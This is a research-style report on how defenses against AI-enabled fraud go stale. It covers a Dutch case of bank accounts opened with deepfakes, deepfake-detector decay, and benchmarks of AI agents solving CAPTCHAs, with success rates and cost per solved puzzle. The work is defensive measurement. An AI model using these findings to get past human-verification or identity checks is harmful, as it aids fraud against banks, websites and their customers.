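# How quickly defenses against AI-enabled fraud go stale as attacker tools improve

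## What it means for a fraud defense to go stale, and how to time it

Banks, websites and schools rely on automated tests to tell a real person from a machine-made imitation. A website shows a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. A bank compares a new customer's selfie with a passport photo, or recognises a caller by voice. A school runs an essay through software that estimates whether a language model wrote it. Each test depends on something that machines did badly when the test was adopted. Generators, the AI models that produce synthetic images, video, speech and text, keep getting better at those things. A defense has gone stale when it still runs but stops far fewer attacks than when it was adopted, because attackers' tools have improved. Measuring how quickly that happens requires dates, and public evidence supplies some of them.

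### One account, opened by phone

In December 2015 the Dutch bank ABN AMRO began letting people become customers using only a smartphone. An applicant sent a photo of a passport or identity card, a selfie, and one euro cent through the payment system iDeal, according to Biometric Update's *ABN Amro banking customers can confirm ID with a selfie*.

A bank that opens accounts this way can put several tests between itself and an impostor. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the rules that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology writes for online identity checks, list them and in some cases cap their error rates. The rules do not bind a Dutch bank, but the building blocks are common ones:

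- Document inspection. Software examines the picture of the passport for signs of forgery. NIST lets it accept up to 10% of fraudulent documents and reject up to 10% of genuine ones.
- Records check. The bank compares the name, date of birth and other details with the issuer's records or another trusted database.
- Face match. Software compares the selfie with the document photo. It may confuse two different people at most once in 10,000 comparisons, and may fail to recognise the right person at most once in 100.
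- Liveness check. This tests that the face before the camera belongs to a live person who is present. It aims mainly at presentation attacks, in which somebody shows the camera a photo, a screen or a mask. Fewer than 7% of such attacks may succeed.
- Forged-media analysis. Software looks for traces of manipulation, and for signs of an injection attack, in which false video enters the system in place of the camera's picture. NIST sets no maximum error rate here. NIST added controls for these attacks only in the latest revision of the guidelines.

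The face-match figure measures how often the software mistakes one person for another, not how often it accepts an image made to resemble the passport holder. NIST warns that comparing faces does not by itself prevent injected fakes.

In 2025 one man got past ABN AMRO's identity check dozens of times. DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026) reported from the trial that he had paired other people's identity documents with deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered likenesses) of his own face. Some of the documents came from social media, and others from people who answered an advert for a flat in Amsterdam, were asked for a copy of their ID and sent it. He told the court he knew nothing about any deepfakes. The court sentenced him to 30 months in prison, six of them suspended, for 47 accounts, according to the news aggregator Drimble's *2,5 jaar cel voor man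 die foto´s vervalste om bankrekeningen te openen* (2026). Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto`s van slachtoffers* (2026) notes that criminals used the accounts for, among other things, scams in which a caller poses as the bank's help desk. A records check would presumably have helped little, since the documents belonged to real people.

Better generators can make a fraud defense stale when it works by judging content. Document inspection, face matching, liveness checks and forged-media analysis all estimate whether a picture or video is genuine. CAPTCHAs do the same with clicks, bank voice checks with speech and AI-text detectors with prose. Other controls don't judge content, so a more lifelike generator doesn't directly weaken them. ABN AMRO's one-cent payment tied the applicant to an existing bank account. NIST's list includes a code sent to a phone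 number or postal address, a check on whether the number has recently moved to a new device, and a notice to the address on record that somebody has just enrolled under that name. These controls have weaknesses of their own, and NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* recommends using both kinds together against identity theft.

### Four dates and three intervals

Timing a defense takes four dates:

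1. Capable model available: the release of a model good enough to defeat the defense.
2. First public break: the first public demonstration that such a model does defeat it.
3. First documented criminal use: the first fraud on record that relied on such a model.
4. Defense replaced: the day its owner withdraws it or puts something else in its place.

Three intervals follow from them.

| Interval | From | To | Likely error in the public record |
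|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first break | Capable model available | First public break | Too long, if nobody tested the defense promptly or published the result |
| Time to criminal use | Capable model available | First documented criminal use | Too long, because frauds surface late |
| Replacement lag | First public break | Defense replaced | Too short, if insiders knew of the weakness before the public did |

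Suppose a capable model comes out in January, researchers break the defense in July, the first known fraud follows the next January, and the bank drops the defense the following July. Time to first break is six months, time to criminal use is twelve, and replacement lag is twelve. For the last six months, customers are exposed to a method that criminals are known to use.

Real cases are less orderly. Criminals do not publish their methods, so a fraud can come before any public demonstration. A defense that is still running has no fourth date, so its replacement lag can only be given as a minimum, which grows every month.

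### What the detection scores mean

We need a numerical definition of "defeat." A detector is a program that estimates whether a generator made an item. It gives each item a score, and its operator treats items that score above a chosen threshold as fake. Recall is the share of fakes that the detector catches at that threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of genuine items that it wrongly flags.

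Take a bank with 1,000 applications, 10 of them fake, and a detector with a false positive rate of 1%. These are averages, hence the fractions:

| | 99% recall | 65% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes caught, of 10 | 9.9 | 6.5 |
| Fakes let through | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| Genuine customers flagged, of 990 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Share of alarms that are real fakes | 50% | 40% |

Half of even the good detector's alarms are false, because genuine customers outnumber fakes 99 to 1. When recall drops by about a third, the number of fakes that get through rises 35-fold. The fraud team would barely notice, because it would handle 16 alarms instead of 20 and could not tell from the alarms alone whether the detector was ageing or fraudsters had sent fewer fakes that month.

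A drop in recall does more harm when fraudsters can try repeatedly. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, a fraudster would need about 100 tries on average to get past a detector with 99% recall and about three to get past one with 65%.

Researchers often report AUROC instead, which is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen fake above a randomly chosen genuine item, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a bank has to choose one, and a detector can do much worse at that threshold than its AUROC suggests. *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection* (Richings, Leblanc and colleagues, 2025) tested a detector on fakes from newer tools. AUROC fell from 99.7% to 90.2%, while recall fell from 98.7% to 64.2%, with about 4% of genuine videos wrongly flagged. The newer fakes still mostly scored higher than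 genuine videos, but more than a third scored too low to be flagged.

The usual measure for CAPTCHAs is Pass@1, the share of challenges that an attacker's program solves on the first attempt. A program with a Pass@1 of 40% gets through 78% of the time if it has three independent tries. The human failure rate on the same puzzle serves as the false positive rate, and it limits how much harder a website can make the test.

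### Why detectors age

Developers normally train a detector on many labelled examples of genuine and fake items, adjusting it until it separates the two, rather than writing rules for what a fake looks like. The detector learns to rely on whatever features distinguish them, and these tend to be traces left by the particular generators in the training set, such as a badly blended edge around a swapped face or a slight warping. A generator that works differently leaves different traces.

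Richings and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute in London, saw signs of this in their own detector, which they had trained on videos labelled only "real" or "fake". When they plotted its internal representation of the videos, the fakes still separated by technique: face swaps, altered lip movements and "avatars" animated from a single photo showed distinct patterns. A detector trained on an older collection, which contained no avatars, placed them somewhere between genuine videos and face swaps. The researchers call this weak evidence, which seems right because it relies on interpreting a two-dimensional plot.

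Their retraining experiment gives firmer evidence. They updated two models on half of the newer collection, one already trained on the older fakes and one trained only to recognise ordinary images. On avatars, the model with deepfake experience reached an F1 score (which combines the share of fakes caught with the share of alarms that are correct) of 61.7%, while the model without it reached 81.2%. Learning the old traces apparently made the new ones harder to learn. When only a few dozen new fakes were available for training, though, the older detector was still the better starting point.

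Retraining works, but someone first has to collect fakes from the new generator. Richings and colleagues say the best results require footage of 100 or more different people. If criminals use a generator that defenders cannot get, collection is the bottleneck. NIST's rules have the same limit, since they require providers to test their software against "available" forgeries, which cannot include next year's.

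Retraining a detector on fresh data also helps only if fakes still contain features that a machine can learn. Early deepfake detectors looked for unnatural blinking, a flaw that generators have since largely overcome. Richings and colleagues say their most significant assumption is that fakes will continue to contain such learnable features.

Adding a second detector may help less than expected. In *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise*, Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues (2026) warn that fraud models trained on the same historical data will miss the same new patterns. Two detectors that each miss 35% of fakes would together miss about 12% if their errors were independent, but the full 35% if they missed the same fakes. Jagtiani and colleagues argue this mainly by analogy with the property company Zillow, whose pricing models all failed in the same direction in 2021, so the size of the effect in fraud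 detection is still an open question.

CAPTCHAs age by a simpler route. They stop working once programs can do the task.

### Gaps in the public record

When researchers publicly break a fraud defense, they show that an attack is possible, but not whether it is cheap or reliable enough for criminals to make a living from. They can often choose their conditions, and they do not have to move stolen money or avoid arrest.

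Evidence of crime, by contrast, arrives late and incomplete. FinCEN (2024), the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, saw a rise from 2023 onwards in reports from financial institutions about suspected deepfakes in fraud schemes. Institutions often found these only when they reviewed a customer's account-opening documents again. The ABN AMRO fraud came to light because one application combined a woman's ID with a man's selfie, and a more careful fraudster might have gone undetected. Omroep Flevoland's *Almeerder (38) langer vast voor oplichting bank* describes what appears to be the same case, without naming the bank, and says that the bank went to the police in May 2025, ten months before the DutchNews.nl report of the trial. The date of the first documented use is therefore best treated as the latest date by which criminals could have started using a technique.

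Failures also get more attention than successes. A detector that blocks a thousand fakes produces no trial or headline, so a collection of known cases will make defenses look worse than they are. Most of the figures that would correct this bias are private. Under NIST's rules, a provider must record how many forged images and videos its software missed in testing, but it only has to give those numbers to organisations that rely on its service, and only if they ask.

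Much of the published evidence comes from companies that sell the defenses. iProov (2025), a vendor of face verification, announced that it was the "first and only" one to meet NIST's new biometric requirements. An accredited laboratory did test the product for injection attacks, which is some evidence in its favor, but the claim about competitors is marketing. Second-hand numbers need checking too. Jagtiani and colleagues put a 2024 deepfake theft in Hong Kong at 25 million Hong Kong dollars, or US$3.2 million, but the CNN headline they cite gives $25 million. Their figure of 79% of financial institutions facing fraud attempts covers all payments fraud, whether or not it involved AI.

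The least certain of the four dates is the starting one, when a capable attack tool was released. A conviction does not establish that date. DutchNews.nl's account of the ABN AMRO trial does not identify the software used to make the images, so the case gives a date of criminal use but no interval. The starting date is open to dispute even when the software is known. Richings and colleagues used a collection of newer fakes from April 2025, but one of the face-swapping programs used to make it first appeared in 2020. The interval changes by years depending on whether that program was already "capable" in 2020 or only once other software had improved its output. An interval is only as reliable as the reason for choosing the release it is measured from, so where two releases are equally defensible, the result should be a range.

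## Distorted text and photo-grid CAPTCHAs, 2000 to 2024

Researchers began publicly breaking CAPTCHAs in 2002, long before anyone could download a general-purpose AI model. For most of the following years they built their own programs, so there is often no model release to count the time to first break from. A more useful measure for this period is how long after a test's launch somebody first broke it.

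### Distorted text

In September 2000 Udi Manber, Yahoo's chief scientist, told computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University that programs were entering Yahoo's chat rooms to advertise and collect personal information, and that spammers were using other programs to open free e-mail accounts by the hundred. Manuel Blum and his student Luis von Ahn responded with puzzles that a computer could generate and mark but not solve (Robinson, 2002, *Up to the Challenge*). Yahoo put an easy version on its sign-up page that showed a single distorted word on a cluttered background. Andrei Broder and colleagues had built a similar test for the search engine AltaVista in 1997.

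Blum and von Ahn wanted people to break the puzzles, since that would mean progress in AI. The first attempt, a modified text-reading program, passed about 20% of the time. It always solved the same puzzles, so Yahoo could have blocked it by removing them. In September 2002, a program by Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik at Berkeley passed more than 80% of the time. Mori and Malik (2003) raised that to 92% in *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter* (176 of 191 images, according to their project page). Their success rate was 33% on a harder version that showed ten overlapping words and asked for three.

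Yahoo's test was therefore less than two years old when the program broke it. This case does have a model date, 2001, because the program adapted a general object-recognition method that Malik and another student had developed that year. The time from that date to the first break was about a year.

Whether a 33% success rate counts as a break is debatable. Mori and Malik thought it did, since a program can try thousands of times. But Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, a study of the market for solved puzzles, pointed out that a low success rate also makes a program easier to detect. If the site-wide share of correct answers drops for several days, the site's owner can infer that software is solving the puzzles and change them.

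Owners did change their puzzles. According to *How to Break CaptchaStar*, Yahoo had a second version in place by 2004, when researchers broke it and five other text schemes. Later in the decade, some defenders responded much faster. In December 2009, a blog reported a proof-of-concept program for attacking reCAPTCHA, Google's CAPTCHA service for other websites. Motoyama and colleagues measured its accuracy at 30% on puzzles from 2008 and 18% on newer ones, compared with 75–90% for people. reCAPTCHA introduced new puzzles within 40 days of the report, and as of mid-2010 nobody had updated the program to solve them. Similarly, one commercial spamming program could pass the default puzzles of four major forum packages in October 2008, but only one by June 2010.

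In most computer-security contests, the attacker produces new variants and the defender has the harder job of recognising them, but CAPTCHAs reverse these roles. Motoyama and colleagues concluded that "the conscientious defender has largely won the war" against software, though they acknowledged that a technological breakthrough could change this.

In December 2013, Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues at Google published *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, which described a neural network they had designed to read house numbers in street photographs. A version trained on distorted text correctly read 99.8% of a test set of 100,000 puzzles from the hardest class of reCAPTCHA. The result does not show that spammers had the same ability at that point, because Google could train on millions of its own puzzles more easily than any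 outsider could.

Google publicised the work on 16 April 2014 in *Street View and reCAPTCHA technology just got smarter*. On 3 December Shet (2014), reCAPTCHA's product manager, wrote in *Are you a robot?* that distorted text on its own was "no longer a dependable test", and introduced its successor. The replacement came 12 months after Google's own result and 12 years after Mori and Malik's demonstration. Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, still found distorted text on 14 of 200 popular sites.

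### The checkbox and the photo grid

The successor was a box labelled "I'm not a robot". Google's software judged how a visitor behaved before, during and after the click, and let most people through without a puzzle. Shet reported that in one week, more than 60% of reCAPTCHA traffic at WordPress and more than 80% at the games shop Humble Bundle got this simpler treatment. Visitors the software could not clear still faced a puzzle, and one new type asked them to pick out every photo that matched a clue, such as cats or turkeys.

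Photo selection was 15 months old when Sivakorn, Polakis and Keromytis presented a program to solve it at a security conference in March 2016 (*I'm Not a Human*). The program solved 70.78% of the photo challenges, in 19 seconds each, according to the talk's abstract. Searles and colleagues cite a companion paper, *I Am Robot*, for a 100% pass rate on the checkbox itself.

In September 2024, Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer reported in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* that they had solved 100% of the photo grids, against 68–71% in earlier work. The improvement is real but smaller than those numbers suggest. Searles and colleagues list an 85% result from 2020, and the percentages also measure different things. Sivakorn and colleagues counted the share of puzzles solved, while the 2024 paper counted the share of runs in which Google's system eventually let the program in. That took 2.7 puzzles on average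 and eight at most, so the 100% is not a first-attempt success rate.

A human tester under the same conditions needed 3.5 puzzles on average and never fewer than two. The difference between the tester and the program could be chance (p = 0.11), and results from one tester are weak evidence about people in general. Still, a CAPTCHA fails its purpose if a program can pass it at least as easily as a person.

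Plesner and colleagues took a publicly available image-recognition model released in January 2023 and trained it further on CAPTCHA pictures. Their result came about 20 months after the model's release. *Robot Visions: Breaking reCAPTCHA at Zero Cost and Zero Shot*, a September 2026 paper, appears from its subtitle to do without this extra training.

### Audio

Websites offer an audio version of the puzzle for people who cannot see it, so they cannot just drop that version when attackers learn to solve it. Plesner and colleagues cite a 2008 program that passed audio CAPTCHAs up to 71% of the time, and Searles and colleagues cite further attacks from 2011, 2013, 2014, 2017, 2018 and 2019. The 2013 attack solved the audio challenge Google used at the time, and in August 2017 other researchers published a low-cost way to break Google's audio test. Google revised the challenge, and researchers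 broke the revised version too.

Defenders had little room to make audio CAPTCHAs harder. In a large 2010 study that Searles and colleagues summarise, people already took 28 seconds on average to solve one and agreed on the answer only 31% of the time. Instead of making the puzzles harder, Google limits how many audio puzzles one user can solve.

| Test | Launch | First public break | Age at first break | Replacement lag |
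|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo's distorted word | After September 2000 | September 2002 | Under 2 years | At most 27 months |
| reCAPTCHA's hardest text | Not known | December 2013 | Not known | 12 months |
| Google's photo selection | December 2014 | March 2016 | 15 months | At least 8.5 years |
| Google's audio challenge | Not known | 2013 or earlier | Not known | At least 10 years, counting revisions as one test |

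The last two lags are measured to September 2024, when both tests were still in use. If the 71% result of 2016 is too weak to count as a break, the photo grid's age at first break rises to almost ten years and its replacement lag, as of September 2024, falls to zero. Because programs can retry, 2016 seems the better date for the first break.

### People against programs

By 2023, programs had better published scores than people on nearly every kind of CAPTCHA in wide use. Searles and colleagues had 1,400 paid participants solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs and compared their results with those of the best attacks in the research literature.

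| Test | People: seconds | People: correct | Programs: seconds | Programs: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkbox | 3.1–4.9 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | Under 1 | 99.8% |
| Google photo grid | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| hCaptcha photo puzzle | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| Slider puzzle | 28–30 | Not known | 5.3 | 96% |

The comparison somewhat favors the programs. Searles and colleagues took the programs' figures from papers published over roughly a decade, each reporting an attack on the version then in use, rather than running the programs themselves. In the distorted-text row, the speed and accuracy come from two different programs, and the accuracy is the 99.8% that Google's program achieved on Google's own puzzles. The human scores for text are also strict. They measure how often people who saw the same image typed the same answer, and they rise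 to 73–93% if capitalization is ignored.

Even with generous allowances, the results in the photo-grid row are bad for websites. If 81% of people and 85% of programs pass, a website can infer almost nothing from a correct answer about whether a person or a program gave it. The test also wrongly fails 19% of people.

People make more mistakes on harder puzzles. On hCaptcha, a rival to Google's service, human accuracy fell from 81% at the easy setting to 71% at the difficult one. In a follow-up study, 174 of 574 participants quit before the end, although they were being paid. Those who solved the puzzles while filling in account-creation forms were more than twice as likely to quit as those who only had puzzles to solve. A shop or bank would lose some of those people as customers.

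### The price of a human solver

Spammers could pay people to solve CAPTCHAs, so they did not have to wait for better software. Motoyama and colleagues traced this trade back to a 2006 job advertisement, then studied it by buying solutions from eight services and signing up as workers at two. In 2007 workers could earn as much as $10 per 1,000 puzzles. A typical offer was $1.50 by mid-2008, $1 by mid-2009 and $0.75 in 2010, when some people earned $0.50. Customers commonly paid $2 per 1,000, and as little as $1. Most services got 86–89% of answers right, typically in about 14 seconds.

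These prices cap what any puzzle can cost an attacker, however hard it is for a computer, because the attacker can always pay a person to solve it. A website can't get around this by making the puzzle too hard for people, because that would shut out its own users.

New kinds of puzzles added little protection. In December 2009, five years before Google introduced photo selection, Microsoft began using a test that asked people to tell photos of cats from photos of dogs. Within six weeks, one service offered to solve it for $4 per 1,000, double its normal rate. The service got 47% right, with a median time of 39 seconds. This was worse than its performance on text CAPTCHAs, but the price was still low.

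Human labour also limited the market for solving software. Motoyama and colleagues supposed that a new program cost $10,000 to write and solved 30% of puzzles correctly. With human workers charging $0.50 per 1,000 puzzles, the program would have to attempt more than 65 million to break even, and the website would probably change the puzzle before then. One service operator told them he had tried automation and found it "a big waste of time".

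Advances in AI therefore changed less for spammers than one might expect from the accuracy figures, because spammers had been able to get past CAPTCHAs for a cent or less each since at least 2006. A general program that keeps working when the puzzle changes removes most of that cost. It also removes the limit on how many puzzles a human workforce can solve, which Motoyama and colleagues put at around a million a day.

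### Why broken tests stayed in use

A tenth of a cent still matters to someone who needs thousands of accounts and earns very little from each. Motoyama and colleagues estimated, from a single earlier study of pharmaceutical spam, that one message brought in about $0.00001. At $1 per 1,000 puzzles, a spammer had to send about 100 messages from a new e-mail account to recover the cost of opening it, and lost money if the provider closed the account sooner. *Cheap CAPTCHA Solving Changes the Security Game*, a post from Princeton's technology-policy centre, CITP, also argued that cheap solving did not make CAPTCHAs useless, but left open whether a charge of $0.002 deters enough abuse.

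The cost of solving CAPTCHAs is clearly too low to deter bank fraud. Motoyama and colleagues tested eight solving services, and the most expensive charged $20 per 1,000 CAPTCHAs. At that price, the man who opened 47 accounts at ABN AMRO would have paid 94 cents in total to have a CAPTCHA solved for each one. CAPTCHAs protect things that are worth little individually and that abusers want in bulk.

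Broken puzzles also survived because providers stopped relying on the answers. On 25 October 2013, weeks before its researchers posted the 99.8% result, Google announced in *reCAPTCHA just got easier (but only if you're human)* that it now judged a visitor's whole interaction with the test. Several readers asked in the comments why Google still showed a puzzle if it already knew who was human. Shet answered the following year that the software's judgement was sometimes uncertain and a puzzle gave it more behaviour to examine. Goodfellow and colleagues likewise argued that their success at reading the text did not defeat reCAPTCHA as a whole.

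The 2024 experiments partly support these claims. In an early round, Plesner and colleagues' program passed until its 21st visit, when Google's system began serving it one puzzle after another. The researchers stopped after about 200. Since the program had been passing until then, something other than the pictures was keeping it out. Later versions of the program got past this layer too. The scoring also depended heavily on browsing history. The program faced an average of 2.7 puzzles with a real user's history and cookies, and 8.4 without them.

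Google's newer version gives each visitor a risk score instead of showing a puzzle. Some real users score badly because they have too little browsing history, so websites that don't want to lock them out often fall back on the photo grid.

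## Puzzle CAPTCHAs against general-purpose AI models

For most of the history of CAPTCHAs, a program that solved one type of puzzle was useless against another. The program that read Yahoo's distorted words in 2002 could not have told a cat from a turkey. When a puzzle stopped working, a website could switch to another, and attackers had to start again. Teoh, Lin and colleagues point out in *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* (2025) that CAPTCHA suppliers could switch puzzles easily because attackers had trained each solver for one type of challenge.

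General-purpose models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini weaken that defense because they can look at a picture, read its instruction and attempt the task, even if nobody prepared them for that puzzle. Researchers call a model an agent when it can also operate a web browser by clicking, dragging and typing. Teoh and colleagues tested a general solver on 26 types of puzzle, and it got 1,577 of 2,600 challenges right, or 60.7%, according to the project page for *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?*. Specialised programs had often scored higher on the type of puzzle each was built for.

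General-purpose models did worse than specialized programs on Google's photo grid, the most familiar puzzle. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs*, which is undated, tested three models from 2025 and allowed several puzzles per trial. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got through in 60% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 56% and GPT-5 in 28%. Plesner and colleagues' dedicated program had got through every time in 2024. When the grid was a single picture cut into 16 squares, each of Roundtable's three models solved less than 2% of the puzzles. Roundtable sells a rival way of telling people from programs, so it had no obvious reason to understate the models' success.

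### One benchmark, May 2025 to February 2026

*Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, May 2025) introduced 225 puzzles of 20 types, inspired by commercial CAPTCHAs. It left out distorted text and simple photo sorting because ordinary programs could already do those. The tasks include adding up dice, clicking icons in a given order, sliding a piece into a gap, and "Bingo", where the solver swaps two cells of a grid to complete a line. People solved 93.3% of the puzzles. The best agent, running OpenAI's o3 model, solved 40%, and the next best solved 25%.

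Each agent tried only one puzzle of each of the 20 types, so a score of 40% means 8 solved, with a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 61%. The paper's type-by-type list shows only seven solved by o3.

In February 2026, several of the same researchers retested some of the old puzzle types with newer models. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reported that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 solved 100% of puzzles that required picking out an animal and 80–90% of Bingo puzzles. It concluded that agents had "rendered traditional CAPTCHAs obsolete".

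The 40% and the 80–100% nine months later aren't directly comparable, because the first covered all 20 puzzle types and the later figures cover only selected ones. All nine models in the 2025 test could already pick out an animal, so later success on that puzzle isn't an advance. Bingo is better evidence of progress because o3 had failed it, although two Claude models had solved the one example they saw. If Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, was the first capable model, the time to first break for Bingo was about three months. If the older Claude models count as capable, there was no delay. These were research puzzles on the researchers' own web pages, so the dates show what models could do but not when any live website's test failed.

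### Twenty-seven new kinds of puzzle

Liu and colleagues then designed 27 families of replacement puzzles, 25 of which a computer can generate and grade without human help. Some ask the visitor to count circles that are visible only while they move, mentally fold a flat pattern into a cube, or assemble an animated jigsaw. In the main test, people solved 98.8% of the puzzles, while GPT-5.2, the best of six models, solved 5.9%.

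The models scored low partly because of how the researchers chose the puzzles. They kept a puzzle family only if Gemini 3 Flash, a fast and cheap Google model, solved fewer than 30% of a trial batch and people solved more than 90% of a sample. Any puzzles selected this way will look hard for Gemini 3 Flash, and probably for similar models. But selection cannot be the whole explanation, because a family could pass the filter with a score of 29%, yet Gemini 3 Flash averaged 3.2% in the final test. The researchers also did not use GPT-5.2 in the filtering.

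GPT-5.2 was tested on only 135 of the 519 puzzles, according to the paper's appendix. Its scores for individual families come in steps of 20 percentage points, which implies five puzzles per family. It solved eight puzzles in total, so its overall success rate was low, somewhere between about 3% and 11%. The results show little about any one family, because a model able to solve 30% of a family's puzzles would still fail all five about one time in six.

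Ordinary jigsaws were one family that already looked weak. Claude Opus 4.5 solved three of five, or 60%, but only one other puzzle in the whole set. An attacker who can keep requesting new puzzles until a jigsaw comes up doesn't need to be good at the other 26 families.

Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) object in *TuringSpace* that several of the puzzle families depend on animation or timed clicks. The agents saw the page as a series of still screenshots, which cannot show a shape that appears only in motion. Ten of the 27 families use moving images and one more requires timed clicks. GPT-5.2 scored zero on all 11 of these and solved 8 out of 80 puzzles (10%) in the other 16. The lack of motion therefore accounts for some of its failures, but it also did badly on puzzles it could see in full. Motion will protect these puzzles only until agents routinely take in video.

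The 98.8% figure for people also needs correcting, because it came from participants with a computing background. Liu and colleagues also tested eight people without one, including two children or teenagers and one person in their eighties. Together they solved 85.2% of the puzzles, and the oldest solved 66.7%. Eight people are too few for a firm estimate, but 85% is close to the 81% of people who pass Google's photo grid. A website that adopted these puzzles might turn away about one in seven genuine visitors at the first attempt.

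### The cost of each solved puzzle

Liu and colleagues argue that attacking their puzzles makes no economic sense, because GPT-5.2 cost $3,122 to run and solved only eight of them. That is $390 per solved puzzle. If the bill had covered all 519 puzzles, a 5.9% success rate would have meant about 31 solved, at roughly $100 each. The slower models could also take between 16 and 77 minutes on a single puzzle, compared with an average of 31 seconds for people.

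An attacker would not choose the most expensive model, however. The family-by-family scores show how many puzzles each model solved, and dividing the bills by those numbers gives very different prices:

| Model | Puzzles tried | Solved | Total bill | Cost per solved puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 135 | 8 | $3,122 | $390 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 135 | 4 | $224 | $56 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 519 | 6 | $50.10 | $8.35 |
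| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 519 | 5 | $28.30 | $5.66 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 519 | 6 | $26.60 | $4.43 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 519 | 14 | $6.50 | $0.46 |

Gemini 3 Flash cost 46 cents per success, about 1/850 of what GPT-5.2 cost. The lower figure is a better guide to what an attacker would pay, and the price of a given level of AI performance keeps falling. But Gemini 3 Flash failed about 36 times for every success, and a website that limits attempts or monitors failure rates would notice so many failures.

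Older puzzles were already cheaper to solve. Wang, Li and colleagues estimated in *COGNITION* (December 2025) that GPT-5 could solve most common types for less than 10 cents each, including failed attempts. They call this comparable to human labour, which they price at 0.5 to 2 cents per puzzle. But if GPT-5's true cost was near 10 cents, it was still at least about five times as expensive as a person.

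Attackers can pay people to solve the new puzzles too, which limits the cost of getting past them. If these solvers charged by the minute at 2010 rates, a 31-second puzzle would cost a few cents at most.

### Where models still fail

The older puzzles are not all obsolete, because AI models solve some types far more often than others. Wang and colleagues tested seven model versions on 18 of the 20 Open CaptchaWorld types. GPT-5 did best, with a success rate of about 60%, and the average was 42%. The average was above 40% on 11 types, which the researchers consider broken because a program with a few retries will usually get through. It was below 20% on six types. After further tests, they judged five of those six persistently hard and recommended similar puzzles to website operators. They attributed the difficulty to the need for exact positions, careful counting or tracking several objects.

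At least two of the five did not stay hard for long. In September 2026 Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *CaptchaArena*, published scores for three commercial models on 4,000 new puzzles of the original 20 types. GPT-5.4 solved 49.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 55.6% and Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 69.2%, compared with 94.1% for people. The results on the five recommended types were:

| Puzzle type | GPT-5.4 | Best of the three models | People |
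|---|---|---|---|
| Place a dot | 88.5% | 88.5% | 100% |
| Click icons in order | 81.5% | 81.5% | 97.5% |
| Pick an area | 37.5% | 37.5% | 97.5% |
| Add up dice | 9% | 22.5% | 83% |
| Select patches of a picture | 9% | 12.5% | 73.5% |

OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-5.4 in March 2026, three months after Wang and colleagues made their recommendation. The public demonstration followed in September, so the time to first break for those two types was about six months. Part of the improvement may come from the test conditions, since Zhang and colleagues let the models act on the page step by step, while Wang and colleagues asked for a single written answer.

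The two types that held up best against the models are also difficult for people. About one person in six fails the dice puzzle, and more than a quarter fail to select the right patches. A website that used only these two would block most programs but also many customers.

Details of a puzzle can matter as much as its type. GPT-5.4 solved 81.5% of Zhang and colleagues' puzzles about clicking icons in order, but only 25% of similar puzzles in *HLL*, a June 2026 benchmark by Song, Su and colleagues. On Bingo puzzles, GPT-5.2 solved at least 80% of Liu and colleagues' version, while the newer GPT-5.4 solved only 20% of Zhang and colleagues' version. A website cannot safely use a published score to predict how a model will do on the site's own puzzles, because the model could do better or worse.

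Song and colleagues also varied the conditions, which makes their results more useful to a website than a single average. They tested ten puzzle types on a plain page, then on a page cluttered with distractions. They made harder versions of five types and ran a stricter test on eight, which required both a correct answer and a record of clicks and drags consistent with a genuine attempt.

| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
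|---|---|---|---|
| Plain page | 90% | 74% | 70% |
| Cluttered page | 79% | 66% | 70% |
| Harder versions | 62% | 24% | 37% |
| Solving process also checked | 24% | 45% | 26% |

Claude Opus 4.6's success rate fell furthest in the strictest test. It had solved 88% of puzzles across the same eight types when only the answer counted. On puzzles that involve sliding a piece into place, its success rate dropped from 98% to 10%. This supports Google's statement, made when it stopped relying on answers alone, that how a visitor solves a puzzle can reveal more than the solution. The evidence is limited because Song and colleagues wrote the checking rules themselves and did not try to reproduce the bot detection that commercial services use.

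Another weakness of averages over puzzle types is that they count a rare puzzle as heavily as a common one. In *MirrorCAPTCHA*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this by identifying the CAPTCHAs on 2,095 real websites, sorting them into 18 categories and weighting each category by how often someone browsing the web would meet it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best among the commercial models. The failures were still concentrated, and Zhang and colleagues note that every agent using one common browser-control framework scored zero on six of the 18 categories.

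### Models from autumn 2026

Most of these tests used models that newer ones have since surpassed. The most recent scores come from *TuringSpace*, which Ding and colleagues published on 20 November 2026. It describes earlier CAPTCHA benchmarks as largely solved and offers 125 new puzzles about space and movement, such as getting a sofa round a corridor corner. The puzzles don't depend on timing, and every clue is visible in a still picture, so an agent that sees only screenshots is at no special disadvantage.

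| Solver | Solved |
|---|---|
| People | 94.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 57.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44.5% |
| Kimi K3 (best model with downloadable weights) | 32.0% |

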